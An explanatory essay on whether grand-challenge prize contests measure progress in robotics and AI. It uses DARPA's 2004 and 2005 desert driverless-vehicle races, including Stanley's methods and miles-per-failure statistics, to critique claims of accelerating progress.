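# Grand-challenge prize contests as measures of progress in robotics and AI

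## How a contest result becomes a claim about progress

A prize contest is a public competition that pays for achieving a stated task by any method. In 1714 the British parliament offered £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea, and Charles Lindbergh later won the $25,000 Orteig Prize by flying the Atlantic alone. Today's *How prizes pushed progress*, a short history of such contests, includes both. In robotics and artificial intelligence the best-known examples come from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which in 2004 and 2005 offered money for a driverless vehicle that could cross a stretch of desert. No vehicle got further than about 7 miles in the first race, but the winner of the second drove the whole 132-mile course. Writers on technology have cited that jump ever since as evidence that progress is fast, or even speeding up. Whether it is good evidence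 depends on what a contest measures, and sponsors want more from a contest than measurement.

### Drawing effort and showing what is possible

An inducement prize names a goal in advance to get people to work on it, whereas many famous prizes, such as the Nobel Prizes, reward work already done. The National Research Council's *Concerning Federally Sponsored Inducement Prizes in Engineering and Science* (1999) divides inducement contests into two types. A best-entry contest rewards the best solution offered within a set time. The Loebner Prize, for example, went each year to the computer program with the most "human" answers. A defined-objective contest can stay open until somebody reaches a specific goal. The difference affects how to interpret the results, because a best-entry contest can produce a winner even when every entry is poor, while a defined-objective contest can end with the prize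 unclaimed.

Economists class prizes as a "pull" mechanism because the sponsor pays for a result, whereas a research grant, a "push" mechanism, pays for work that might lead to one. The sponsor of a prize doesn't have to guess which method will succeed. Challenge Works (2026) argues that this lowers the barriers to entry and brings in competitors whom a grant committee would have overlooked. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* (2020) reports that experts usually see prizes as an alternative to grants and procurement contracts, but not a replacement for them.

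A contest is meant first to draw effort to a problem and second to show the state of the art. The economist Heidi Williams, in *Innovation inducement prizes*, gives the Ansari X Prize as an example of a pure demonstration. It went in 2004 to the first private team to fly a three-person craft to a height of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. The prize was meant to prove that a private team could do this, and nobody expected the winning craft to be ready for ordinary customers.

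Prize contests are meant both to measure progress and to speed it up, and these purposes interfere with each other because a measurement is most useful when it doesn't change what it measures. A better result in the second round of a contest may mean that the field is moving quickly, or it may mean that more people worked harder on this one task.

Adding entrants can change a contest's likely headline from failure to success even if no vehicle improves. Suppose each vehicle in a race has a one in ten chance of finishing, independently of the others. With five entrants, the chance that at least one finishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. With twenty, it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

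There is evidence that prizes attract more entrants in this way. In *Inducement prizes and innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas studied the awards that the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered at its yearly competitions between 1839 and 1939. They found large effects on the number of entries and some effect on the quality of patents in the same period. Medals had more effect than money, which suggests that the size of a cash prize is a poor guide to how much effort a contest attracts.

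The distortion is probably greatest in the most newsworthy contests. The National Research Council reasoned that a prize for something close to existing products and skills induces little extra work, since firms already have their own reasons to try. A prize for something far beyond existing products and skills induces much more. "Grand challenges" are the second type almost by definition. The winning machine's abilities are real, but the interval between two results is a bad basis for a growth rate, because a surge of effort that happened once may not happen again.

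For most contests, nobody knows how much of the progress the prize induced. To find out, one has to estimate how the technology would have developed without the prize. Williams calls this the fundamental problem of evaluation, and she found very few studies that had managed it. According to the notes to the Research Council's 1999 report, the extra effort due to the Loebner Prize was difficult to determine. In 2026, Challenge Works still describes systematic evidence on whether an innovation would have happened anyway as "emerging", partly because sponsors tailor each prize to its problem and few prizes are similar enough to compare.

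### How DARPA came to offer prizes

The US government was late to adopt prize contests. When the National Academy of Engineering held a workshop on them in April 1999, the Baldrige award for quality management was perhaps the only explicit inducement contest under federal sponsorship, according to the National Academies' *Introduction* to the workshop report. In the National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations*, the steering committee recommended "limited experiments" with a time limit and evaluation at set intervals, using prizes to complement grants and contracts.

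Section 244 of the defence act of 5 October 1999 let DARPA's director award cash prizes for research and prototypes with a possible military use. It capped the total at $10 million a year, required a senior official's approval for any contest paying more than $1 million, and set the power to expire in September 2003. *Today* credits the academy's study with leading to the DARPA Grand Challenge. The study's workshop came before the act, but the printed study already quotes the act, so the order of events is less clear than that account suggests. The prize for the 2004 race was $1 million, the most DARPA could offer without the senior official's approval. Congress kept the power in force, and the U.S. Code's *Prizes for advanced technology achievements* now extends it to the military departments and allows procurement contracts as prizes.

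The 1999 act also required a yearly report to Congress on the military applications of the winning work, the sums paid, and how well the methods of soliciting and judging entries had worked. The report did not have to estimate what would have happened without the prize. DARPA used prizes to get things built, and it was other people who treated the results as a measure of progress.

### The acceleration argument

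The acceleration argument is that a sudden improvement in a contest shows fast or accelerating progress in technology as a whole. Its best-known version is in *Race Against the Machine* (2011), by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?* includes a long extract.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee start from an earlier book, *The New Division of Labor* (2004), in which the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane arranged tasks along a spectrum. It runs from tasks that follow known rules, such as arithmetic, which computers do easily, to pattern recognition tasks, whose rules nobody can write down. Levy and Murnane's example of the second kind was a truck driver turning left against oncoming traffic. So many factors bear on the turn, they wrote, that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind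 it. Brynjolfsson and McAfee take the failed race of 2004 as support for that judgement, then turn to October 2010, when Google announced that it had self-driving cars. They present driving as a task that exemplified what computers could not do in 2004 and what they could do six years later.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee explain the change with a story from the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The inventor of chess asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. After 32 squares the emperor owes about 4 billion grains, the yield of one large field, which he can supply. In the second half of the board the pile outgrows Mount Everest. Brynjolfsson and McAfee then estimate when computing reached the second half. They start in 1958, when the US Bureau of Economic Analysis added information technology to its categories of business investment,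 and assume that computing power doubles every 18 months (the usual reading of Moore's law, an observation about the number of transistors on a chip). Thirty-two doublings take 48 years, which gives 2006. They conclude that Google's car, IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson and instant machine translation are early products of the second half.

Their next book, *The Second Machine Age* (2014), retells the story, with the driverless car as one of several examples of sudden progress. The book persuaded its reviewer in strategy+business (*Moore's Law is still changing everything*) that technological change is accelerating faster than ever.

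Taken apart, the argument has five premises:

1. The failed race and Levy and Murnane's judgement show how far computers were from driving in 2004.
2. Google's cars of 2010 did what Levy and Murnane had thought out of reach.
3. The difference between 2004 and 2010 is progress in the technology, and not a change in the task, in the help the machines had, or in the effort spent on them.
4. Exponential growth in computing power produced that progress.
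5. The same growth feeds all digital technology, so similar jumps will follow elsewhere.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee describe a slightly lower starting point for automated driving than Levy and Murnane did. They say Levy and Murnane held that driving in traffic "is not automatable", but the lines they quote are milder and include an important exception: putting such knowledge into software was "at present" enormously difficult for "all but highly structured situations".

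Google's announcement, *What we're driving at* (2010), describes cars that had driven 140,000 miles, including on Lombard Street in San Francisco and the Pacific Coast Highway. It also reports that a trained driver always sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, while a second person in the passenger seat monitored the software. Before any test, someone drove the route in an ordinary car to record lane markers and traffic signs, so the software had a map of the road in advance. Mapping a road beforehand gives the situation structure, so part of Google's success falls within the exception that Levy and Murnane had allowed. It is only part because no map could show what other drivers would do.

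Brynjolfsson and McAfee mention the mapping data but call the cars "fully autonomous", and they explain the person at the wheel as a concession to driving laws, whereas Google gave safety as the reason. They also cite 1,000 miles driven without any human involvement, a figure that is not in Google's post. The Associated Press' *Google tests cars that can steer without drivers* (2010) says only that the cars drove 140,000 miles without much human intervention. Google's announcement did not include a count of interventions, which readers needed to judge how much "much" was. Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote in 2011 that the challenge of driving on populated roads "has largely been met", but driverless taxis were still years away.

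Effort did not stay constant either. A large company had taken up the problem and hired people from the contests: the technical leader of the team that won DARPA's 2007 race, the software lead of the 2005 winners, and the builder of a driverless motorcycle that had entered a desert race. Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute (2010) lists several more of its own people on the project. This is good evidence that the contests mattered, since they trained and drew attention to the people who went on to do the work, but it counts against treating 2004 and 2010 as comparable measurements of progress.

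The chessboard analogy is the weakest part of the argument. The doublings concern computer hardware, and nobody had shown that driving skill doubles when transistor counts do. Between March 2004 and October 2005, hardware went through roughly one doubling, while the best distance in the desert grew about eighteenfold, so something other than chips must account for most of that improvement. Brynjolfsson and McAfee themselves cite the computer scientist Martin Grötschel's estimate that computers became 43 million times faster at a standard optimization problem between 1988 and 2003. Faster processors gave a factor of 1,000, which is what ten doublings in fifteen years would predict. Better algorithms, which the chessboard analogy leaves out, gave a factor of 43,000. The InfoQ reviewer of *The Second Machine Age* makes a related complaint that the book passes over neural networks and deep learning,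 a plausible direct cause of many of the advances it describes.

The 2006 date is also uncertain. With a doubling time of 12 months, Moore's original figure, the second half of the board begins in 1990; with 24 months, it begins in 2022. The starting year comes from a change in how a statistical office classified investment. An exponential curve also has no midpoint where its character changes, since every square on both halves of the board holds twice as much as the one before it. Brynjolfsson and McAfee admit that nobody can place computing on the board precisely, but their explanation for the timing of the surprises depends on that placement.

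The last step generalizes from driving to everything else. InfoQ notes that the book's examples are anecdotes, all about problems that looked hopeless until somebody solved them almost overnight. The book leaves out problems that stayed hopeless. Its forecast has held up far better than its reasoning. Computers won at Go in 2016 and have since done much that would have astonished readers in 2011. The inference is still weak, though, and people continue to draw it from new contests.

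### Benchmarks and the measure-target confusion

In *Measuring progress in robotics* (2019), the philosopher Vincent Müller raised a different objection, which would stand even if effort and help had stayed the same. He asks when a robot contest qualifies as a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed task with a fixed scoring rule that anyone can run again under the same conditions.

His answer distinguishes robots that compete against each other from robots that compete against a task. In football, each side's result depends on its opponent, so a 3–0 win this year is not comparable to a 3–0 win last year. Javelin throwers are measured by distance, so their results can be compared even if they throw in different cities. A robot contest can be a benchmark, rather than just a ranking of that day's entrants, only if the machines are measured on a task, as in the javelin, and the organisers control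 the conditions well enough for somebody to reproduce them at another time or place.

Controlling a contest's conditions, however, can make its results less general. Müller observes that the detailed rules of RoboCup football, a yearly robot tournament, make performances comparable from one contest to another, but that a good team might do badly under different lighting or on a different surface. RoboCup Rescue varies its conditions on purpose, which makes it harder for a team to prepare for one particular arena but also makes scores harder to compare from year to year.

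Transfer is how far performance in a contest carries over to other tasks and conditions. Müller writes that performance on a benchmark is performance on that benchmark only. If an autonomous car reaches a certain speed on a closed track, "this says nothing about its performance on a different track", or on the same track with traffic. He contrasts the car with a welding robot, which will make as many welds a minute in the next factory as in the first, because the manufacturer can specify the conditions and the next factory can reproduce them.

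Müller's claim that a result carries no information about a second task is too strong if taken literally. It would be true only if the result was equally likely whether or not the machine can do the second task, which is hard to believe of two similar tracks. A car that has driven 132 miles of desert is more likely to do well in the next desert than a car that stopped after 7. Müller allows for this elsewhere. His welding robot transfers because the two factories are alike, and likeness comes in degrees, as he says experimental control does. He later grants that progress on a good measure implies at least some progress towards the target, which would be false if scores never carried over. He supports his stronger claim with examples but offers no measurements of transfer.

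Success in a contest supports predictions of success in similar or easier conditions, but the support weakens as the new conditions add things the test left out. An empty desert course, for example, could not show how a vehicle would deal with traffic. Failure supports predictions of failure in harder conditions. A car that cannot cross an empty desert is unlikely to manage a busy junction, so Brynjolfsson and McAfee could reasonably read the 2004 race as support for Levy and Murnane. Success in the desert the following year did not similarly support the opposite claim about city streets.

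Müller's main point is that once people start to aim at a score, they treat a better score as if it were the progress that the score was meant to track. He calls this the measure-target confusion and traces it to a law that the social scientist Donald Campbell formulated in 1979. Campbell held that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it should monitor. People choose an indicator because it correlates with something they care about. Once rewards depend on the indicator, people look for the easiest ways to raise it, and some of those do nothing for the thing itself. The indicator then rises but no longer tracks that thing as well as it did. Müller's everyday example is the scientist who sets out to improve a citation score instead of the science.

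His evidence from engineering consists of two conversations. In 2011 an official who funded robotics research told him that the field had plenty of benchmarks and demonstrations, and that systems which worked beautifully at a project review might not do much afterwards. In 2012 a senior speech-recognition researcher told him that shared benchmarks had been extremely useful to that field but had also held it back, because people designed systems to the test and ignored whatever it left out, such as gestures and facial expressions. Two anecdotes do not establish how common the problem is, though both come from people with no obvious motive to disparage their own fields.

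A prize contest is more prone to this confusion than most measures because it attaches money and fame to the score from the first day. Extra effort produces a better machine sooner, but effort aimed at the peculiarities of one course may produce a machine that is better only on that course. Müller would still keep benchmarks, but he would add real-life tests and expert judgement, and keep reminding everyone what the score was for.

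### What to ask of a contest result

Two results show improvement only if they are on the same scale, so the first step in comparing rounds of a contest is to check what changed between them. Organisers alter courses, rules and time limits, often to keep a contest interesting or safe, and these changes alone can raise or lower a score.

People more easily overlook the help that entrants had, such as a map made in advance, a person with a remote control, or a chance to practise on the course. Such help can be legitimate, but later accounts can quickly leave it out, as happened with the Google cars.

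It also matters how many times the feat was repeated. Müller remarks that a robot's performance varies between attempts, just as a runner covers different distances in different twelve-minute tests. A vehicle that finishes half of its runs and one that finishes 99 in 100 look the same on a day when both finish. Over ten runs, the first has about one chance in a thousand of finishing every time, and the second about nine in ten. Most contests award prizes for success on a single day, but regular use requires something much closer to ten successful runs in a row.

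The last consideration is what happened after the contest. In 1992 a group of American electric utilities offered $30 million for an energy-efficient refrigerator, and Whirlpool won on the technical specifications the next year. But to collect most of the money, Whirlpool had to sell at least 250,000 of the winning model by 1997. Sales fell short, which many observers blamed on the price, and Williams records that Whirlpool never received the prize. If the sponsors had judged only the specifications, the contest would have been recorded as a success.

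## The desert races of 2004 and 2005

DARPA held the Grand Challenge twice, on different routes through the Mojave Desert. Both times, vehicles had to drive a long course over rough tracks in under ten hours, with nobody on board or steering remotely. The fastest vehicle to finish in time would win the whole prize.

The choice of task shaped what the results could measure. Congress had set a goal that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), only a few research groups were working on driverless vehicles. They tested very slow prototypes on very difficult terrain and assumed that Moore's law would make the vehicles faster later. The race reversed these priorities. Entrants faced a hard test of fast driving, at roughly 15 mph over a long distance, but navigation was easy because DARPA supplied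 a dense trail of GPS positions to follow. DARPA's own chart of the problem puts following such a trail at the easiest level of route-finding.

### The 2004 race

DARPA received 106 applications, asked each team for a technical paper, and received 86 papers. It invited 25 teams to a qualifying round at the California Speedway in March 2004, and 21 took part. The qualifying course was about 1.4 miles long, with fixed and movable obstacles, and eight vehicles finished it over five days. DARPA let 15 vehicles into the race, so at least seven of them had not finished the qualifying course. Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2004) describe the entry from Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team in *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain* and say it was the only robot to qualify under the original rules.

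Thirteen vehicles set off from Barstow, California, on 13 March 2004 to drive 142 miles to Primm, Nevada, but none got there. Two other teams had withdrawn before the start, although some later accounts count all 15 as starters. The table gives each vehicle's distance and the reason it stopped, along with the same team's distance in 2005.

| Team | Miles in 2004 | Why it stopped in 2004 | Miles in 2005 |
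|---|---|---|---|
| Red Team | 7.4 | Left the track on a mountain switchback and caught on a bank of earth | 132 (both vehicles) |
| SciAutonics II | 6.7 | Ran into an embankment on Daggett Ridge | 16 (one joint entry) |
| Digital Auto Drive | 6.0 | Stuck behind a football-sized rock after a pause | 26 |
| Golem Group | 5.2 | Too little throttle to climb a steep hill | 22 |
| Caltech | 1.3 | Went through a fence and could not get back | 8 |
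| TerraMax | 1.2 | Backed away from bushes several times, then could not proceed | 132 |
| SciAutonics I | 0.75 | Left the route and could not find it again | see SciAutonics II |
| CIMAR | 0.45 | Tangled in wire | 14 |
| ENSCO | 0.2 | Flipped over at its first right-angle turn | 81 |
| Virginia Tech | 0 | Brakes locked in the start area | 44 and 39 (two vehicles) |
| Axion Racing | 0 | Circled the wrong way in the start area | 66 |
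| CajunBot | 0 | Brushed a wall on the way out | 17 |
| Palos Verdes High School | 0 | Hit a wall in the start area | Did not qualify |

The best run of the 2004 race, by the Red Team's converted Humvee, Sandstorm, was still poor. The vehicle hit a fence post after 8 minutes 43 seconds and a second one 19 seconds later. It then drove into a third post and pushed against it for almost two minutes before knocking it over. At 23 minutes it struck a boulder. Less than two minutes later it cut the inside of a hairpin bend, dropped its left wheels over the edge and spun the rubber off its front tyres. Recording the run as 7.4 miles and one failure leaves out the earlier collisions.

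Sandstorm's problems came mainly from its software and planned route rather than its sensors. Urmson and colleagues found that the sensors had located the fence posts correctly, but the steering software had not planned a way round them, a weakness the team already knew about. Before the boulder, Sandstorm was following the road, but the team's planned route ran about a metre left of centre and gave the software very little room to deviate. In the hairpin, a filter discarded usable laser data and left the vehicle following GPS blindly. The team blamed much of this on its schedule, which left too little time to test the software fully. DARPA had opened the contest in February 2003, only 13 months before the race, so the 2004 results reflect the performance of hurried prototypes.

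### The 2005 race

In June 2004 DARPA announced a second race and doubled the prize to $2 million. Applications rose to 195, of which 35 came from returning teams. This time DARPA relied on demonstrations (DARPA, 2006). Its staff judged 136 videos and visited 118 teams, whose vehicles each drove three runs on a 200-metre course. Forty-three teams went on to a qualifying round at the same speedway, on a 2.5-mile course with a steep slope, a narrow gate and a 100-foot tunnel that blocked GPS signals.

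The best 23 started the race on 8 October 2005, on a 132-mile route that began and ended at Primm. Stanley, a Volkswagen Touareg from Stanford University, won in just under 6 hours 54 minutes, averaging 19.1 mph. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm and H1ghlander came next, followed by the Gray Team from Louisiana. A fifth vehicle, the 15-ton truck TerraMax, finished the next day but exceeded the ten-hour limit. Among the other teams new to the race, the Desert Buckeyes covered 29 miles, Insight Racing 26, Mojavaton 23, IVST 14, Princeton 10, Cornell 9, MonsterMoto 7 and the MITRE Meteorites 1. DARPA reports that all but one vehicle beat the best distance of 2004.

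DARPA gave entrants similar help in both years. Shortly before each start, teams received a disc with the route as a list of GPS waypoints, each with a speed limit and a width for the corridor that vehicles had to stay in. The list had 2,586 waypoints in 2004, or one about every 290 feet, and 2,935 in 2005, or one every 237 feet. Teams had about three hours to work with the list in 2004 and two in 2005.

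The rules forbade any steering after the start but let people edit the route beforehand. Carnegie Mellon did this in a mobile office with 13 route editors, three speed setters, three managers, a statistician and a strategist, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*. They checked the course against satellite images, elevation maps and laser scans from nearly 3,000 miles of reconnaissance driving. Then the team's leader, William "Red" Whittaker, chose target finishing times of 6.3 hours for H1ghlander and 7.0 for Sandstorm, and the software adjusted the planned speeds to match. Sandstorm took 7 hours 5 minutes, according to PBS's *Red Team*, so its time was partly a human decision about how much risk to take. That makes it hard to conclude much from the 11-minute margin of victory.

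### How Stanley found the road

Stanford's team prepared its route automatically, in about 20 seconds on a laptop. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes the team's vehicle in enough detail to show what it computed while driving and what DARPA had supplied.

DARPA supplied a corridor between 3 and 30 metres wide that generally followed the road, so Stanley never had to choose between tracks or search for a way across country. Thrun and colleagues write that the race required no global path planning and was mainly a test of finding the road and avoiding obstacles at speed. Still, the waypoints were not accurate enough to follow blindly. In Beer Bottle Pass, a narrow mountain descent near the end, a bank of earth reached well into the corridor. Stanley drove an average of 66 centimetres to the right of the corridor's centre there, and the team suspects that driving that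 much further left would have been fatal in many places.

The software needed the car's position and tilt to place obstacles on a map. It estimated both 100 times a second by combining data from GPS, motion sensors and wheel speeds, and could keep estimating them during GPS outages of up to two minutes.

Five laser range finders on the car's roof pointed forwards and downwards at different angles. Each sweep measured the distance to 181 points, and successive sweeps built up a three-dimensional picture of the ground as the car moved. The software divided the ground into a grid. It marked a cell as an obstacle if two nearby points in it differed in height by more than a set amount, such as 15 centimetres. It marked other cells with readings as drivable and cells without readings as unknown.

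This rule worked badly on its own. The lasers hit the ground up to 30 metres ahead, so an error of less than half a degree in the car's estimated tilt could make a flat road look blocked. In the team's test data, the software labelled 12.6 per cent of drivable ground as an obstacle. The team then noticed that the false heights came mostly from pairs of points measured at different times, because the tilt estimate had drifted in between. They replaced the fixed rule with a probabilistic one, which marks an obstacle only if

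P(|Z₁ − Z₂| > δ) > α

Here Z₁ and Z₂ are the measured heights of the two points, δ is the height that counts as an obstacle, and α is the probability required before the software acts. The model treats the height difference as uncertain, with a variance that grows in proportion to the time between measurements. The software therefore requires a larger height difference between an old reading and a new one than between two fresh readings before it reports an obstacle.

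The team chose the settings by having a person drive over clear ground. The software labelled the strip under the car as drivable and the strips to either side as obstacles, then searched for the settings that best separated them. The labels were crude because the side strips were often perfectly flat, but false obstacles still fell from 12.6 per cent to 0.002 per cent, while the share of the side strips marked as obstacles barely changed.

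The lasers could reliably detect obstacles only about 22 metres ahead, which was far enough to drive at 25 mph, but the team thought it needed 35 mph to finish in time. A camera could see much further, but no fixed rule could identify a road as the surface, light and dust changed. Stanford's software took a patch of ground that the laser data had just shown to be drivable, located it in the camera image, and used its colours as examples of road. It then looked for similar colours up to about 70 metres ahead. It kept updating these examples, so it could adapt from pavement to grass in less than a second.

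The team used the camera only to control speed. If the camera found no clear road for 40 metres ahead, Stanley slowed to 25 mph, a speed at which the lasers were enough on their own. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without the camera the car would have had to stay at 25 mph throughout and would have finished in about 7 hours 5 minutes, possibly behind Sandstorm.

Stanley also slowed for slopes and bumps. The shock from a bump rises roughly in line with speed, so after a hard jolt the software cut the speed enough to keep the next similar jolt within a limit, then raised it gradually. Both the limit and the rate of recovery came from a recording of a human driver. Speeds calculated in advance from DARPA's limits and the sharpness of the turns governed 68.2 per cent of the race distance. Rough or steep ground slowed the car for 18.1 per cent, the camera for 13.1 per cent and loss of GPS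 for 0.6 per cent.

For steering, the software compared possible paths ten times a second, each shifted to the left or right of a smoothed line along the corridor. It penalised paths that hit obstacles, left the corridor or strayed from the middle of the road, where desert tracks have the fewest rocks. A separate controller kept the car on the chosen path with the rule

steering angle = θ + arctan(kx / u)

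where θ is the angle between the car and the path, x is the sideways distance from the path to the front wheels, u is the speed and k is a constant that sets how sharply the car corrects. The first term turns the wheels parallel to the path and the second points them towards it, more gently at high speed. For small errors, x shrinks in proportion to e^(−kt), where t is time.

None of this needed unusual hardware. DARPA had told entrants that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically drive either course. Stanley, the 2005 winner, carried six computers, of which three ran the race software, one recorded data and two sat idle. If computing power had been the main obstacle, Stanley's team probably would not have left a third of its computers unused, which weakens the acceleration argument's appeal to Moore's law.

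Stanley's stream of laser data stalled 17 times, nearly all between miles 22 and 35, and in four cases the car swerved sharply to avoid obstacles that did not exist. Once it drove up on a bank, and once it swerved across an open lake bed. The bank happened to be drivable, but the same fault in Beer Bottle Pass could have ended the car's race.

### Miles per failure and the threshold effect

Comparisons of the two races usually use the best distance in each, 7 miles in 2004 and 132 miles in 2005. Each figure describes only one vehicle, and the length of the course limited the second, since Stanley might well have driven farther. Miles per failure covers the whole field. It is the total distance driven by all vehicles divided by the number of runs that ended in failure, so a vehicle that finishes adds miles without adding a failure.

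In 2004, 13 vehicles drove about 29 miles in total and all of them failed, an average of 2.25 miles per failure. In 2005, 23 vehicles drove about 1,112 miles with 18 failures, an average of 62 miles per failure. The average distance per failure increased 27-fold in 19 months, equivalent to doubling about every four months.

To turn this into a chance of finishing, suppose that every mile carries the same small risk of failure, however far the vehicle has already come. If a vehicle averages m miles per failure, its chance of covering a distance d is

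P = exp(−d / m)

With 62 miles per failure, the chance of covering 132 miles is about 12 per cent. With 2.25 miles per failure, the chance of covering the 142 miles of the 2004 course is less than one in a billion billion billion. Nobody should take that second figure literally, but it shows that a finish in 2004 was extremely unlikely.

Whether 62 miles per failure is good enough depends on how reliable a vehicle must be. At that rate, it has an even chance of covering 43 miles without a failure, a 90 per cent chance of covering 6.5 miles, and a 99 per cent chance of covering only 0.6 miles, which is too short a distance to be useful for a supply convoy that must arrive 99 times in 100.

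The formula also explains why the improvement looked so sudden. Suppose miles per failure had doubled steadily every four months from its 2004 level, and DARPA had held a 132-mile race with 23 identical vehicles after each doubling.

| Months after March 2004 | Miles per failure | Chance that a given vehicle finishes | Chance that at least one of 23 finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | practically nil | practically nil |
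| 4 | 4.5 | practically nil | practically nil |
| 8 | 9 | practically nil | 0.001% |
| 12 | 18 | 0.07% | 1.5% |
| 16 | 36 | 2.6% | 45% |
| 20 | 72 | 16% | 98% |

Reliability grows at the same rate throughout the table, but the chance that any vehicle finishes stays near zero for a year and then climbs from 1.5 to 98 per cent in eight months. This is the threshold effect, in which a steady gain in reliability looks sudden because only finishing the whole task counts. Someone who knew only whether any vehicle had finished would have seen no progress until the spring of 2005 and then a breakthrough.

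Stanford recorded how often its car, the eventual winner, failed between the two races, but nobody measured the whole field. The team counted a failure whenever a human driver had to take over, a stricter standard than the race's. Thrun and colleagues report about 1 mile between failures in December 2004, nine months after the first race, and 20 miles in July 2005. At the July rate, the car would have had roughly a one in 700 chance of driving 132 miles without help. They report no failures in the last 418 miles before the qualifying round.

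Driving 418 miles without a failure did not assure Stanley of victory. A car that averaged only 140 miles between failures would have about a 5 per cent chance of driving that far without one, so Stanley's true average could have been that low. If it was, Stanley had a 39 per cent chance of finishing the race.

A constant failure rate is a simplification. It predicts about 2.7 finishers out of 23 in 2005, whereas five finished. That excess could be luck, since the model gives about a one-in-eight chance of five or more finishers. The timing of the failures is better evidence that the vehicles differed in reliability. The field averaged about 40 miles per failure over the first 43 miles, but the eight vehicles still running after that averaged about 169, even though the hardest pass was still ahead of them. The weak vehicles had dropped out early. The overall figure of 62 miles per failure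 is therefore an average over very unequal vehicles, and with only 18 failures behind it, chance alone could have moved it anywhere between about 40 and 100.

### Whether the two races are comparable

Miles per failure depends on both the road and the vehicle. The 2004 route climbed Daggett Ridge and reached mountain switchbacks by mile 7. The 2005 route began on a dry lake bed, where vehicles could drive at up to 40 mph, and its hardest stretch, Beer Bottle Pass, came at the end. Vehicles in 2005 could therefore cover many easy miles first, which inflates that year's figure.

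The difference between the routes can explain only part of the gain, because most of the 2004 vehicles never reached the mountains. Nine of the 13 stopped within 1.3 miles, four of them without properly leaving the start area. An open lake bed might have saved the ones that ran into a fence, wire or bushes, but it would not have helped Virginia Tech's vehicle, whose brakes locked. The 2005 route was not easy after the lake bed either. It had more than 50 turns of at least 90 degrees, and in many places a vehicle that left the centre of the track soon sank into soft sand.

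One vehicle's runs on both routes also provide a rough check. Princeton's entry, Prospect Eleven, stopped after about 9.6 miles in the 2005 race. PAVE's *2005 Grand Challenge*, the account by Princeton's autonomous-vehicle group, attributes this to software that failed to delete records of obstacles the car had already passed. Thousands of these records accumulated and overloaded the computers. The team fixed the bug by changing one line of code in three places and returned to the desert. The car then drove most of the 2005 course, including Beer Bottle Pass at night, and the whole 2004 course, including the ridge that had stopped the leaders. The team steered around some mud and ruts by hand. *Prospect Eleven* (2006), the team's journal paper, claims only that the car drove "extensive portions" of both courses.

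These were not race conditions, and miles per failure cannot be calculated without a count of the times somebody took over. But if Prospect Eleven, which had come 19th out of 23, could get over Daggett Ridge with a little help, the 2004 route was probably within reach of the better vehicles of 2005. The bug also shows that a small difference may separate a 10-mile car from a 100-mile car, since Princeton did not have to change the car's ability to detect rocks or follow a track.

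Eleven teams from the 2004 race started again in 2005, and all of them got further. Counting one vehicle per team, they drove 558 miles with nine failures in 2005, or 62 miles per failure, up from about 2.4 in 2004. The whole field also averaged 62 miles per failure in 2005, so new entrants do not explain the gain either, although the winner was a new entrant.

The improvement looks much smaller in the qualifying rounds. In 2004, eight of 21 teams finished the short course. In 2005, 23 of 43 finished at least one run, so the share rose only from 38 to 53 per cent. These counts are not strictly comparable. The 2005 course was harder to finish because it was longer and included the tunnel, but teams had at least three attempts and needed to finish only once to be counted. DARPA had also chosen the 2004 teams from technical papers and a few visits, whereas it watched every vehicle drive before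 choosing the 2005 teams.

Thrun and colleagues report that 11 of 43 teams finished the first run in 2005, and that 13, 18 and 21 finished the next three. The share that finished on the first attempt was therefore smaller than in 2004. Inverting the formula gives rough figures for miles per failure on the speedway of about 1.5 in 2004, 1.8 in the first run of 2005 and 3.5 in the fourth. The gain was thus between 1.3-fold and 2.4-fold, compared with 27-fold in the desert. Part of the difference arises because DARPA sent only the better half of the 2005 group to the race. Much of the rest is probably due to the courses. The speedway had gates and obstacles packed into 2.5 miles, while long stretches of the desert track had little to hit for a vehicle that could stay in the middle. The 27-fold gain applies to these vehicles on these two desert routes and should not be used as a growth rate for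 automated driving in general.

Finishes nearly doubled between the first run and the fourth, in only about a week. Teams worked more than 12 hours a day on repairs and got to know the course, which explains the improvement much better than any advance in technology. The same must have happened on a larger scale between the two races. Carnegie Mellon's robots covered more than 3,500 kilometres of desert trails before the second race, according to *A Robust Approach to High-Speed Navigation for Unrehearsed Desert Terrain*. Stanley had driven itself more than 1,200 miles, partly on the 2004 course. New machines often improve quickly at first because their most common faults are the easiest to find, and that early rate of improvement is unlikely to last.

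The total cost of this effort is not on record. DARPA spent about $7.8 million on the 2005 event in addition to the prize, but its report doesn't say what the teams spent, and they could not charge their expenses to government contracts. The 43 teams in the qualifying round together had more than 1,000 members. Stanford had about 50 people and the backing of Volkswagen, Intel and others. The Red Team had more than 100 members, and PBS lists its budget as "Priceless". Without the teams' costs, nobody can work out how much of the gain came from spending more and how much from using money more effectively.

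### What the race measured well

The race was a good test of its own task. DARPA found that scores on the videos, the site visits and the qualifying course all correlated with results in the desert. It published no coefficients, but the starting order supports the finding. DARPA ranked H1ghlander, Stanley and Sandstorm as the top three after qualifying, and they took the first three places in the race. If qualifying results had been unrelated to race results, the chance of those three finishing in the top three, in any order, would have been one in 1,771.

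Performance over a few miles at a speedway partly predicted performance over about 132 miles of desert. This is a modest example of the transfer that Müller's stronger claim would rule out, though DARPA had designed the speedway course to resemble the desert. The prediction could still be badly wrong for a single vehicle. Prospect Eleven had driven an almost perfect last qualifying run and started as tenth seed, but the effects of its bug built up over miles, so a short course was unlikely to expose it.

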